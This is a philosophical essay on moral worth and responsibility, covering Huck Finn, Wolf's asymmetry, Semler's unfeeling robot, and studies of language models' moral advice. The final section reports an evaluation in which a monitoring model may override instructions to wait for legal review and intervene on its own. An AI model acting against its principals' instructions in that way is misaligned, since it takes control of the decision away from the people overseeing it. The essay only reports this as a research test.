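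The shopkeeper example is another reason to doubt that praise and blame are symmetrical. He treats people fairly for money and earns no praise, but an ordinary robber who hurts people for money is certainly to blame. Indifference to other people cannot make a helpful act admirable, although it can make a harmful act worse.

Arpaly concludes that a right act is praiseworthy when the agent does it for the reasons that make it right. Julia Markovits holds a similar view. The main alternative view requires the agent to be concerned with rightness itself. Sliwa holds that an act has moral worth when the agent is motivated by a concern to do what is right and by knowledge that the act is right. Zoë Johnson King holds that the agent must do the right thing deliberately.

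Arpaly objects that a concern for rightness is not enough to earn praise. She imagines Ron, who believes that killing people is wrong only if they belong to his ethnic group. He would like to kill Tamara, but she belongs to his group and he wants to do the right thing, so he spares her. He deserves no praise, because Tamara's ethnicity is not what makes it wrong to kill her. Sliwa's account probably avoids this problem because it requires knowledge, and a belief based on such a bad principle hardly seems to be knowledge.

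A second objection is that good people care about their friends and neighbours, not only about doing right. Someone who visits a friend in hospital purely because it is the right thing to do may seem to miss the point of the visit. But a concern for rightness can stop people from acting wrongly out of good motives. *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (Bennett 1974) describes a sick child who clings to his mother and screams when she tries to hand him to a doctor. If she acted only on her pity, she would keep hold of him. The same pity leads her to comfort him at night, when that is the right thing to do, so a critic of Arpaly could say that she does right then partly by luck.

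The two theories agree about the helpful psychopath. He neither knows nor cares that his acts are right, so they have no moral worth on Sliwa's or Johnson King's view. On Arpaly's view, he seems to be in the same position as the shopkeeper, except that he acts for enjoyment instead of money. Cheering up a lonely neighbour is right because it is good for her, but he does it because he likes seeing her cheered up.

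But this depends on what he wants. Suppose he could either watch a film of actors pretending to be happy or make his neighbour happy after he has moved away, when he will never hear of it. If he chooses the film, he wants to see people looking happy. If he chooses the neighbour, he seems to want her to be happy for her own sake, even if he never thinks of her happiness as a reason. Arpaly might then have to praise him, because she does not require people to know that their reasons are moral ones, but he would no longer be much like the man Nelkin describes.

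### Huck and Jim

In chapter 16 of *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck and Jim are rafting down the Mississippi and nearing the place where Jim will be legally free. Huck starts to feel guilty about Miss Watson, who owns Jim and has never done Huck any harm. He has grown up among people who treat slaves as property, so he thinks helping Jim is stealing from her. He sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. As he paddles away, Jim calls out that Huck is the only friend he has. Two men hunting for runaway slaves then ask Huck whether the man on his raft is black or white. He tries to tell the truth but cannot get the words out, and says the man is white. Afterwards he feels that he has done wrong, and he blames his own weakness.

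Bennett sees this as a conflict between a bad morality and sympathy, meaning a feeling for someone rather than a judgement about what to do. He points out that all of Huck's reasons are on the side of his conscience. Huck thinks about what he owes Miss Watson, and about a stranger who owns Jim's children and might lose them. What Jim calls out makes Huck feel sick but gives him no argument for protecting Jim.

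Arpaly thinks Huck deserves no praise if that is all that happens. His reluctance would be like the soft spot people have for animals with big eyes, and he would not be acting for a reason. On the reading she prefers, Huck is "a good boy with imperfect knowledge". He talks to Jim every day during the journey and sees that Jim has much the same knowledge, worries and superstitions as he does. He comes to treat Jim as a person without ever concluding that Jim is one, and to his surprise he apologises to him. If Huck cannot betray Jim because he has come to see him as a person, he acts for the reason that makes his act right.

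We can distinguish the two readings by supposing that Huck is hiding a murderer who is as frightened and friendly as Jim but means to kill again. If Huck were merely soft-hearted, he would protect the murderer too. On Arpaly's reading he might not, because his reluctance to betray Jim depends on something about Jim that makes betraying him wrong.

On Arpaly's reading, Huck has almost none of the moral understanding that Alison Hills describes. He cannot explain why he should protect Jim, because he doesn't believe that he should. Anna, the nurse with the memorised list, would at least have the correct verdict if her list covered his case. Yet Huck gives weight to Jim's interests when he acts, as David does to the patient's wish for privacy. Huck is nearly the opposite of Clara, who can explain everything about the diary but does not care. Arpaly's theory therefore allows an act to have moral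 worth when the agent lacks even shallow moral understanding.

Sliwa's theory does not allow this, because Huck cannot know that protecting Jim is right unless he believes it. His lie to the two men therefore has no moral worth on her account, though she could still admire his loyalty. James Montmarquet also denies that the act is praiseworthy, because Huck does not believe that he should help Jim. *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) rejects Montmarquet's argument. Some Kantians instead argue that Huck's case fits their view. *Huckleberry Finn and the Motive of Duty Thesis* (2026) argues that Huck is implicitly committed to Kant's principle of humanity, which requires people to treat one another as ends and never merely as means, and that his actions are therefore consistent with Kant's view about acting from duty. But if Huck can have this commitment while sincerely denying what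 follows from it, the Kantian view is very close to Arpaly's.

Even if Huck deserves praise, he lacks sound moral principles to guide him when his sympathy fails. After the men leave, he decides to stop bothering about right and wrong and do whatever comes handiest. Bennett thinks this will turn out well as long as Huck's sympathies are broad and kind, but he also thinks principles help people behave decently when they are angry, depressed or feeling mean. Huck protected a friend he had lived with on a raft, but he might have done nothing for a stranger in chains whom he met on a bad day.

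### Doing right by accident

Johnson King argues against praising Huck for doing right. She holds that a person does something accidentally if she has no idea that she is doing it, and that people deserve no credit for what they do accidentally. Huck has no idea that he is doing the right thing, so on her view he deserves no credit for doing it.

Holton, in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, gives a counterexample to her principle. To turn right without skidding, cyclists have to lean right, and they do this by first turning the handlebars briefly to the left. Most cyclists don't know they do this, but it is no accident, since they learned to do it and do it reliably whenever they need to.

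The counterexample works against the principle, but Holton doesn't think Huck is like the cyclist. Cyclists don't notice the movement, whereas Huck notices that he has protected Jim and spends some time reproaching himself for it. Holton also thinks it would be baffling if Huck consistently treated Jim with respect and knew that they trusted each other, yet saw nothing good in protecting him. He calls the condition Arpaly attributes to Huck "moral blindsight", after patients who can respond to objects they are not aware of seeing, and he doubts that Huck has it.

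He finds evidence in the versions of the chapter that Twain prepared for a reading tour in the 1890s. In one, Huck adds that he couldn't tell "whether I was doing right or doing wrong". In another, Huck scolds his conscience for being impossible to please, because it would have kept him awake for a week if he had given Jim up, and now it will keep him awake because he did not. On this reading, Huck is confused about whether he is doing wrong, rather than firmly convinced that he is, and he already half recognises the case for protecting Jim as a moral one.

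Arpaly replies that her argument does not depend on what Twain meant, and Markovits likewise thinks it is enough that we can imagine such a boy. Holton answers that readers admire Huck after many pages about his friendship with Jim, and we cannot assume they would feel the same about a boy whose mind worked differently. This makes Huck less convincing as proof that someone can respond to moral reasons while mistaken about what is right. But it does not help Sliwa much, because a boy who cannot tell whether he is doing right does not know that he is. His act would still have no moral worth on her account, although most readers admire it.

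Arpaly also gives more familiar examples, such as a student who waves a copy of *Atlas Shrugged* and preaches selfishness, then loses sleep helping his classmates. He may sincerely believe this mistaken theory and still forget it when a friend needs help. It would be odd to call his help accidental, since he helps because his friends need it, and their need is also what makes helping right.

### Wolf's asymmetry

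Huck says that he tried to tell the men the truth and couldn't. If he was really unable to betray Jim, does he deserve credit for not doing it? Thomas Reid, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, would have said no. An ancient author wrote that the Roman statesman Cato was good because he could not be otherwise. Reid replied that, taken literally, this praises Cato's constitution, which Cato did not make, rather than Cato himself.

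Susan Wolf disagrees with Reid. Wolf (1980), in *Asymmetrical freedom*, argued that a person can be responsible for a right act even if she could not have done anything else, but that she is responsible for a wrong act only if she could have. As Russell explains, Wolf derives both claims from a single condition:

1. A person is responsible for an act only if she was able to do the right thing for the right reasons.
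2. Someone who does the right thing for the right reasons has this ability, because she is using it.
3. She therefore deserves praise whether or not she could have acted differently.
4. Someone who does wrong is not using the ability, so she is responsible only if she had it anyway.
5. Blame therefore requires that she could have done otherwise.

The argument gives a plausible result for Arpaly's Huck. He deserves no less praise for being unable to betray Jim, because his inability comes from seeing that Jim is a person. A post on Oxford University Press's blog discusses Huck together with JoJo, the dictator's son. Neither chose the upbringing that taught him terrible values, but Wolf would praise Huck and excuse JoJo.

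Few philosophers have accepted the asymmetry. Gary Watson wrote in 2013 that Wolf and Nelkin were, as far as he knew, the only people who held it. Fischer and Ravizza object that people can be unable to do otherwise even when their powers of reasoning are undamaged. If the act in Frankfurt's example is a robbery, Jones cannot avoid committing it, since Black is ready to interfere. But he commits it for his own reasons while able to understand moral reasons, and he seems blameworthy. This is a strong objection to the last step of Wolf's argument, but it does not affect the claim that blame requires an ability to grasp moral reasons, because Jones has that ability. Erasmus Mayr defends only a restricted asymmetry, based on the difference between the norms that make an act right and the norms that guide a person's deliberation.

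Nelkin thinks that praise and blame both require the ability to respond to moral reasons, and that only blame also requires the ability to act differently. The asymmetry she defends concerns the second ability, so it is consistent with her argument from the symmetry of kindness and cruelty, which concerns the first.

Another difference between praise and blame bears more directly on understanding. A person deserves praise only if she responds to a moral reason, or on Sliwa's view knows that her act is right, and she gets no praise for an ability to do this that she did not use. She can deserve blame without having responded to anything. In one of Arpaly's examples, Jeanne hurts Joseph's feelings by being rude. If she comes from a place where nobody minds such language, the harm is an accident. Suppose instead that she is letting off steam after a long day without caring how he feels, or that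 she enjoys hurting him. Arpaly blames her in the second case for a lack of good will, and more in the third for ill will. Blame for lacking good will has no counterpart in praise, because nobody deserves praise just for lacking ill will.

So praise requires more than blame in one respect, since the agent must actually respond to moral reasons. Nelkin and Talbert disagree about whether blame requires the ability to respond to them, and the case of the helpful psychopath does not settle the question. Mistakes about blame usually do more harm than mistakes about praise. The lonely neighbour loses very little if she thanks a psychopath who never cared about her, but Erik may lose years of his life if a court imprisons him for failing to see a reason that he could not have seen. Vilhauer (2015), in *Free Will and the Asymmetrical Justifiability of Holding Morally Responsible*, argues that even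 if praise and blame require the same kind of control, we need stronger reasons to believe that a person had it before we treat him as blameworthy.

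## The robot that reasons about morality but feels nothing

Huckleberry Finn feels for Jim but cannot say why he ought to protect him. Semler describes an agent that is nearly the opposite. In this example, computer scientists ask philosophers to help build a robot that can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does. They can give it any capacity except consciousness.

Semler means phenomenal consciousness, the subjective feel of an experience. If the robot touched a hot stove, it would detect the heat, pull its hand away and avoid the stove in future, but it would feel no pain. It would still have access consciousness, which means that its memory and reasoning could use the information it takes in. The robot example directly raises the question of whether an agent with no feelings could understand morality, which the case of psychopaths cannot answer because they have some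 feelings.

### Véliz's argument from pain

In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) argues that a thing without feelings could not be a moral agent. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves just as a person would, but has no experiences. Véliz accepts that we can imagine a zombie doing good or harm, such as giving to charity or betraying a friend, since a hurricane does harm too. But she thinks it makes no sense to call the zombie responsible for either. She treats algorithms and robots as rough real-life versions of the zombie.

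Set out in steps, the argument is this:

1. To understand what it means to inflict pain on someone, an agent has to know from experience what pain is like.
2. A thing that feels nothing therefore does not understand what it is doing when it hurts someone.
3. A thing that feels nothing also cannot value anything. Its "values" are at most items on a list, perhaps with a number for how much each one weighs.
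4. What cannot value cannot act for moral reasons, because a reason has to matter to the agent.
5. Responsibility requires moral understanding and the ability to act for moral reasons.
6. A thing that feels nothing is therefore not responsible for what it does.

Véliz requires only some sense of what pleasure and pain are like. Someone who has never given birth, for example, can still sympathise with a woman in labour. Véliz does not think that such experience guarantees moral agency, since psychopaths have it too.

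Véliz claims that nobody can learn what pain is without having felt it, and that nobody can treat pain as a reason without having feelings. One claim could be true without the other. A doctor born without the ability to feel physical pain does not know what a burn feels like, but she may give her patients' pain a great deal of weight. Erik, the psychopathic robber, has presumably felt pain himself, but he cannot see his victim's pain as a reason to stop. The doctor is not a counterexample to Véliz's view, because she has felt fear and grief and so has some sense of what suffering is. Only an agent that had never felt anything could be a counterexample, and Semler admits that no known agent understands morality without being conscious.

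Some of Véliz's examples are too simple to isolate the role of feelings, because the programs lack a great deal else. One is a chess program that cannot give up chess for philanthropy, and another is software that advertises worthless degrees to poor people without wondering whether it should. Véliz also wrote that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, only program it differently. People now argue with language models and get them to change their answers, though it is unclear whether this counts as persuading them with reasons.

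### Semler's four capacities

Semler tries to show that the robot could have each of four capacities that moral agency requires: action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding.

On the standard view, acting intentionally requires beliefs, desires and intentions. Semler has little trouble explaining how there can be beliefs without feelings. Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country, so she takes her passport to Zurich, but the belief does not feel like anything. Desires are harder to explain this way, since wanting something often does have a feel. In Semler's example, Thea wants a marker so that she can write on a whiteboard, but she need not feel any longing for it. She wants to write on the board to share what she knows, and that desire may not feel like anything either. Semler relies on a popular view that defines a desire by its role in combining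 with beliefs to produce action. A critic could answer that Thea's wish for a marker counts as a desire only because she is someone who enjoys some things and hates others, and Semler's example does not rule this out.

The obvious difficulty with moral concepts is pain. People have a first-person concept of pain from feeling it, but they use a third-person concept when they think about someone else's pain. The robot would have only the third-person concept. It would know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that pain changes how they act and that causing it is bad. Semler thinks this is enough for the robot to know its obligations.

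Raffaele Rodogno sets a higher standard. He compares an agent without moral emotions to a blind person with a device that identifies the frequency of the light from whatever she touches. She can tell red things from blue ones, but he thinks she cannot grasp the connection between colours and moods, because that connection depends on what the colours look like. Semler replies that she can learn that blue calms people, and even which brain mechanisms explain the effect. It would be implausible to say she has no concept of red at all.

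Semler argues that the robot could respond to moral reasons because there are many ways to find out about them. It might learn from a brain scan or a bystander that someone is in pain. Véliz objects that responding to a reason requires feeling its pull. Semler answers that if we learned that someone had made a series of sensible moral decisions without being influenced by feelings, we would not call her unresponsive to reasons. Feelings help people notice moral problems quickly, but fear and frustration also lead them into bad decisions.

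### Understanding without experience

Semler uses Alison Hills's account of moral understanding, which lists six abilities and doesn't mention feeling in any of them. Paulina Sliwa's account seems less favourable to the robot, because she thinks that experiencing something can teach a person why it is wrong. But she also allows for other ways to understand, so Semler concludes that the robot would lack only one of them. Its understanding might be less rich than a person's and still be enough for moral agency.

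Semler argues that even something with no experience at all could grasp what it does to others, and supports this with examples of people who lack a particular experience. Mel has been sad, but it would be presumptuous of her to claim that she understands depression through her own sadness. Someone who has never been a refugee can see that being one matters morally. A man can understand what is wrong with how his colleagues treat a woman at work, and if we denied this, we would excuse him too easily when he failed to understand it. People also understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, though they have no idea what its suffering is like.

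These examples are less helpful than they seem. Mel's case suggests that ordinary sadness is not enough to understand depression, but it might still be necessary. Perhaps we can think about an octopus's suffering only because we have suffered ourselves.

Semler recognises that everyone in her examples has felt something, so the examples do not refute the view that moral understanding requires some small amount of experience. She asks defenders of that view to explain why knowing that pain is bad is not enough for understanding that it is wrong to hurt people, and how having felt something bad helps a person understand the rest of morality.

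The second question has a fairly good answer. Toothache, homesickness and humiliation feel very different, but each is bad for the person who has it. Someone who has had one of them knows what it is for an experience to be bad, and can apply that knowledge to experiences she has never had. The first question is easier to answer with a specific case.

### What the robot would miss about a burn

Suppose the robot works on a hospital ward and looks after Leo, an eight-year-old who has spilled boiling water over his arm. It knows the temperature at which skin blisters and how long the wound will take to heal. It knows that Leo wants the pain to stop, and that a very deep burn can hurt less than a shallow one because it destroys the nerves.

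Véliz would expect the robot to rely on proxies, signs that usually accompany what matters morally but are distinct from it. A programmer might tell a robot never to make anyone cry. This rule would usually prevent suffering, but it would also stop the robot from vaccinating children or changing Leo's dressing. The programmer can add exceptions, but new cases will keep turning up. This is a good objection to a robot that follows a rulebook, as Anna the nurse follows her memorised list. But Semler's robot could work out that changing Leo's dressing is worth the tears, because it knows what the tears are a sign of and why the wound needs cleaning.

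The robot would not obviously misjudge how much the pain matters either. To weigh an hour of pain against a permanent scar, it would have to ask patients, or look at what they give up to avoid pain. But a surgeon who has never had a serious burn has to do much the same.

A second robot on the ward would be a harder test. Boiling water splashes its arm and damages the casing. It pulls away, reports the damage and asks everyone to keep the kettle away. On Semler's account of desire, it wants to avoid the water just as Leo does, but only Leo is in pain. In *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), a doctoral thesis supervised by Véliz and Hills, Semler assumes that only conscious beings can be wronged. If so, scalding the second robot does not wrong it, even though scalding Leo wrongs him.

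The first robot cannot explain this difference by saying that Leo wanted to avoid the water, because the second robot wanted that too. It has to say that the burn felt bad to Leo. It can say this, and it can learn that people and many animals have feelings while robots like itself do not. But it has never had a feeling, so it is a little like Bruno, who can recite that a diary is private without grasping what follows from that. A human nurse might be no better than the robot at telling whether an unfamiliar animal was in pain, but she would know what she was trying to find out.

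Véliz therefore seems right that something that has never felt anything would miss part of why burns are bad. Like Eleanor, who believes on a friend's word that eating meat is wrong, the robot has to take it on trust that burns feel bad and that this matters. But it might still treat Leo's pain as a reason, since people often give weight to things they know about only from others. If the robot moves the kettle because the water would hurt Leo, and would do so even with nobody watching, his pain makes a difference to what it does.

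Semler imagines a zombie that has harmed someone, can explain why this was wrong and offers to compensate the victim. She asks why we shouldn't hold it responsible just because it doesn't know what the harm feels like. If the robot scalded Leo to save time, it would know that the water would hurt him and that the act was wrong for that reason. The gap in its understanding seems too small to excuse it, provided Leo's pain can matter to it at all.

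### Whether anything could matter to the robot

Véliz denies that anything could reason about morality but feel nothing. She describes her view as Humean, because Hume thought that people need sentiments as well as beliefs to move them to act morally. If a robot offers to carry someone's heavy shopping, she says, the fact that the person is struggling is an instruction to the robot rather than a reason for it to help.

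Semler begins her reply with hedonistic psychological egoism, the theory that people do everything for their own pleasure. If it were true, a robot that could not enjoy helping would have no motive to help. But most philosophers reject it and think people sometimes act for the sake of others or because an act is right. Kantians think that doing the right thing should not depend on feelings at all.

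This does not quite answer Véliz, because one can reject egoism and still hold that people need feelings to care. A nurse who comforts a patient out of sympathy is not seeking pleasure, but she still feels sympathy.

Semler's better reply is that the robot can have desires in the sense that Thea wants a marker, and that it can desire that other people do well. It might even want more for others than for itself, since satisfying its own desires would give it no pleasure. Véliz would call this desire an item on a list with a number beside it. But people also give some considerations more weight than others, so giving the desire a weight cannot be the problem. In the diary example, David treats the patient's privacy as a reason in itself and may feel nothing about it, yet it would be odd to say that her privacy does not matter to him. Véliz could reply that David has felt other things, but then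 the two sides seem to disagree about what caring is rather than about what the robot would do.

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser drew a practical conclusion from a similar claim in 2015. They were writing about autonomous weapons, which choose their own targets. According to *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), they thought that existing objections to these weapons tended to depend on shortcomings that might not last. They wanted an objection that would still apply to a weapon that chose its targets perfectly. In outline, they argued:

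1. Someone who kills in war ought to do it for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason requires an attitude such as a belief, a desire or a judgement that something counts in favour of the act.
3. Machines have no such attitudes.
4. An autonomous weapon therefore cannot kill for the right reasons, however well it chooses its targets.
5. There is therefore always a moral reason against using one to kill, though other reasons may outweigh it.

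In support of the first step, they imagine a racist soldier who kills only legitimate targets, but out of hatred. It seems wrong to deploy him even though he kills nobody he shouldn't. They also imagine a sociopathic soldier, who is closer to the weapon than the racist is. Unlike the weapon, the racist acts for a reason, though a bad one. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) uses this difference to argue for the opposite conclusion. Real soldiers will probably act for the right reasons but may not, so it is morally preferable to send a machine that cannot act for the wrong ones.

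Both sides of that exchange assume that the machine acts for no reasons, but Semler holds that her robot does act for reasons. Purves and his colleagues had much simpler machines in mind, with narrow skills and no ability to hold a conversation. They also argued that nobody can reduce moral judgement to rules for a machine to follow. Semler replies that this would be a problem with how people program machines, not with a lack of consciousness, and that her robot need not follow rules. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, find it plausible that robots will lack empathy and other capacities that humans need to make moral decisions. But a robot may be able to use something else in their place. Semler thinks that working out what other people feel, without sharing it, could be enough.

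### What it would mean to hold the robot responsible

Semler expects some readers to object that her robot is not a true moral agent. She replies that it acts intentionally, has beliefs and desires about moral matters, responds to moral reasons and understands them. She adds that anyone who thinks only conscious actions count has to explain why, and risks implying that people are not moral agents whenever they act without awareness. But a critic can easily avoid this implication by requiring an agent to be conscious in general without requiring every act to be conscious.

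She does not expect her argument to convince people who, like P. F. Strawson and David Shoemaker, give emotions a central place in responsibility. This is a large concession, because much of the dispute about blaming psychopaths is about resentment. If resentment includes the thought that the wrongdoer deserves to suffer, as Gideon Rosen holds, it could never fit a robot that cannot suffer, however well the robot understood what it did to Leo.

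The argument from fairness also changes. R. Jay Wallace and Gary Watson think it is unfair to treat people harshly for ignoring moral demands they could not grasp. But in her thesis, Semler holds that nothing anyone did to a robot like this would wrong it. On her view, people could reprogram it, destroy it or even punish it for things it had not done, if that had good results. If she is right, harsh treatment would not be unfair to the robot even if it understood nothing. Its understanding would still matter to other questions, such as whether scalding Leo showed disregard for him and whether it made sense to demand an explanation from the robot.

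Véliz worries more that if people blame an algorithm, the humans who designed it, bought it or failed to supervise it may escape blame. She thinks locking a robot in a cell would be mere show, because a thing that values nothing cannot lose anything by it. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* replies in effect that blame could still be useful, because military robots will make mistakes and will need to recognise when humans are blaming them and respond properly. This is a good reason to build robots that correct themselves, but not to think they deserve blame. Véliz's worry is likewise a reason not to treat robots as responsible, whether or not they are. People can also blame both a robot and its makers, as they blame both a careless employee and the manager who should have trained him.

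### Moral agents that are not responsible

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders avoid much of this dispute by separating moral agency from responsibility. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) summarises the three criteria for agency they proposed in a 2004 paper. An agent interacts with its environment, acts without constant outside direction and changes its behaviour through experience. Floridi and Sanders count an agent as a moral agent if it can cause moral good or evil. It need not have a mind, so they speak of "mind-less morality". They call it "accountable" for the good or evil it causes, meaning only that it is the source. To be responsible, it would also need the right intentional states.

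Suppose the hospital's boiler learns when patients wash and heats the water to suit them, and one morning it scalds Leo. On this view, the boiler may be a moral agent that is accountable for the burn. The engineers can identify it as the source and change it or switch it off without asking what it understood. This is sensible, but they could do the same if they called the boiler a faulty machine. Calling it accountable also doesn't settle who should apologise, which Leo's mother might reasonably ask.

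Véliz objects that morality is about evaluation, so it makes no sense to identify something as a moral agent unless it could appropriately be praised or blamed. In reply to Floridi and Sanders, *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) raises the question of whether a machine that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for what it does. Calling the machine a moral agent does not answer this question, because its designer may still be to blame for letting it change in dangerous ways.

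Semler's thesis suggests an intermediate category, which she calls a deontic moral agent. Such an agent can act wrongly but need not be responsible for it. It must be able to act intentionally and have moral concepts, which rules out a boiler. A responsible moral agent must also respond to moral reasons and have moral understanding.

Formosa and colleagues are more cautious than Semler about agents without consciousness. They describe a toaster whose designer has added a light to warn people when it is too hot to touch. The toaster itself has no moral aim, though its designer did. They then imagine a toaster that turns the light on because it has reasoned that it ought to warn people. They think even this toaster would be too limited to count as a moral agent, because it can only make toast and switch a light on or off. A system that could reason like this in a wide range of new cases might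 be a moral agent in a limited sense, though they allow that it might only appear to deliberate. It would not be a moral patient, which is something others have moral duties to. Floridi and Sanders had dismissed the idea of a moral agent that is not a moral patient as "utterly unrealistic".

### Decisions that should stay with humans

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, argues that it would sometimes be unprejudiced to prefer a human to her robot, even if the human was no better at making moral decisions. Her thesis gives two examples. In the first, a mechanic has to decide whether Mel can jump the queue because she needs to get home to her sick cat. A robot that weighed everyone's claims properly would do just as well as a human. In the second, a commander has to decide whether to send a soldier on a mission that might kill her. Semler thinks we should prefer a human for this decision,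 even if the robot would weigh the same considerations equally well.

One of her reasons is that soldiers and their commanders need a sense of solidarity, which a robot could not share. Another is that we expect a commander to feel the weight of the decision and to feel bad if it was wrong. Semler makes a similar point about companies. After an oil spill, a company can pay compensation and change its safety procedures, but people also want somebody to feel terrible about it. These are reasons to prefer someone who has feelings, human or not, so they would also count against a human commander who felt nothing.

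She also argues against robot jurors. Jurors are supposed to be the defendant's peers, and a robot could not relate to a defendant as an equal or take a full part in blaming or forgiving him. She adds an argument from Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, who think it matters that some decisions are made by people subject to the same rules. A human juror could one day be the defendant, but a robot would never be subject to the judgements it passed on others. This seems a better reason to reject robot jurors than their lack of feelings, since sympathy and anger can also distort a juror's verdict.

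Doctors are a less clear case. Semler thinks that a robot would suit a single appointment or a screening, but that patients may have reason to want more from someone who treats them for a long time. A robot could change Leo's dressing once, but if he needed skin grafts over several years, he might want a doctor who felt for him, even if her medical advice were the same as the robot's.

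## Language models that give sound moral advice

Semler's robot is imaginary, but people already take moral problems to language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text to produce more of it. In several experiments, people rated the models' advice as highly as an expert's. It is harder to find out whether the models understand the reasons they give, which is partly a separate question from whether they feel anything.

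Delphi, an early system of this kind that Liwei Jiang and colleagues presented in 2021, learned from a large collection of people's moral verdicts. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) accept that Delphi modelled common moral intuitions well, but deny that this made it competent. They compare such systems to a program that perfectly predicts how people answer mathematics questions. The program would be a poor mathematician because it would repeat people's mistakes, such as the belief that multiplication always makes a number bigger.

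In a 2022 study, Albrecht and colleagues tested language models that outscored people on ethics questions. The models made basic mistakes that people rarely make, and the researchers could reverse their verdicts by rewording a question without changing anything morally important. Anna, the nurse with the memorised list, would have the same problem if her list said "diary" and someone asked her about a journal.

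Later models still do not match people's verdicts exactly. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study that compared text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o with 940 people who rated 60 situations. The models' ratings correlated highly with the human averages but differed clearly from them in 52 situations. The models tended to rate good acts higher, and bad acts lower, than people did. These differences are weak evidence against understanding, because someone who judges cruelty more harshly than the average person may understand it just as well.

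### Advice for readers of the New York Times

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' moral problems in The Ethicist, a New York Times column. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, compared his advice with GPT-4's on 20 dilemmas. The newspaper published these after GPT-4's release, so the model could not repeat his answers. They also showed the model one of his replies as a guide to his style.

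The raters were 100 people recruited online, 69 business students and an expert panel of academics and clergy, 17 of whom responded. They did not know who or what had written the advice. Some rated single answers for usefulness on a scale from 1 to 7, and gave GPT-4 and Appiah similar ratings, with an estimated difference of 0.11 points in GPT-4's favour (95% confidence interval −0.26 to 0.48). Others read both answers to a dilemma and chose GPT-4's as the more useful 57% of the time. The experts chose it 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them made this comparison, so their slight preference could easily be due to chance.

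Meincke and colleagues then tested whether people would accept advice from a machine. Before reading any advice, participants in one group said they would rather hear from an AI than from a human expert in only 27.4% of cases. A second group read both answers, labelled by source, and found the AI's more useful in 46.8% of cases. Without the labels, the figure was 53.7%. The advice was the same with and without labels, so the labels made people less likely to find the AI's answer more useful. The rise from 27.4% is harder to interpret, because the first group said whom they would prefer to hear from and the others said which advice was more useful.

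Danica Dillion and colleagues found a larger advantage for a later model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 Americans rated advice from Appiah and GPT-4o on 50 dilemmas. They thought GPT-4o's advice was more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, and about as nuanced. However, Meincke and colleagues point out that GPT-4o may have seen some of Appiah's columns in training.

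These ratings show that many readers find the advice useful and notice no serious mistakes in it. Anna could not have earned such ratings, because few of the dilemmas would be on her list. But high ratings do not show that the advice is right. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to treating the quick judgements of online raters as more reliable than Appiah's long reflection. The expert panel's ratings only partly address this objection, because the panel was small and its members rated usefulness too.

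Raters may also reward good writing. GPT-4o used more moral and positive language than Appiah, which may explain some of its advantage. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 299 American adults rate moral evaluations by GPT-4 and by people, and the adults preferred GPT-4's. A reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes this preference to style. Meincke's team reduced the problem by having GPT-4 imitate Appiah, but they acknowledge that they could not separate the substance of the advice from how smoothly it was written.

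In four of the dilemmas, people were less likely to prefer the AI once they had read its advice. These dilemmas were less emotional than the others (one concerned moving unattended beach gear), and Appiah gave clear instructions, while GPT-4's advice was more abstract. Bruno, who can recite why a diary is private, could produce such abstract advice. Four dilemmas are too few to support a general conclusion, but they suggest that checking whether the adviser can apply a reason to the details of a case is a better test than asking which answer people like.

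### Performance and competence

"A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models" (Julia Haas and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) distinguishes moral performance from moral competence. The philosopher Joshua May, a co-author, explains in UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, that a model performs well if it produces morally appropriate output, and is competent if it does so because of the morally relevant considerations.

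This competence does not obviously require concern for anyone. Clara, who understands the objection to reading the diary but does not care about the patient, still bases her verdict on the patient's privacy. If a colleague asked her for advice, she would give the right answer for the right reason. A model could therefore be morally competent in May's sense without David's concern for the patient.

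Haas and colleagues think that tests of performance face a facsimile problem. According to *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026), the problem is that a model may imitate the form of moral reasoning without having any stable commitments. People can do this too, but we can find out whether Bruno is doing it just by changing a fact or two in the case. A language model has learned from so much writing about ethics that it may have seen the changed case as well.

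Haas and colleagues therefore want experimenters to invent cases that nobody has written about, including some where the answer people seem to expect is wrong. They also want experimenters to vary each case systematically, making some changes that should affect the verdict, such as adding that a husband lied to his wife to keep her birthday party a surprise, and some that should not, such as moving the lie from Monday to Tuesday. They cite a study in which models gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or open-ended. May does not think any current model is morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be.

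Libert and colleagues ran a test much like this on nine frontier models, using three scenarios. In one, a model monitoring an industrial site detects a chemical leak. Its instructions tell it to wait for legal review, but the evidence suggests that waiting will cause serious harm, and it can enter a code to intervene at once. In another, a support agent decides whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer. In the third, a financial company's agent decides whether to answer a privacy question directly or only link to the policy.

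The researchers wrote five versions of each scenario with the same facts in different words. They also varied the stakes over five levels, which in the first scenario ranged from a contained breach to the poisoning of a wildlife reserve and a nearby school. They ran each of the 25 combinations 100 times on every model. Either choice was defensible, so no model lost marks for intervening or for waiting. But a model's choices should not depend on the wording, and as the harm increases they should move in one direction or stay the same.

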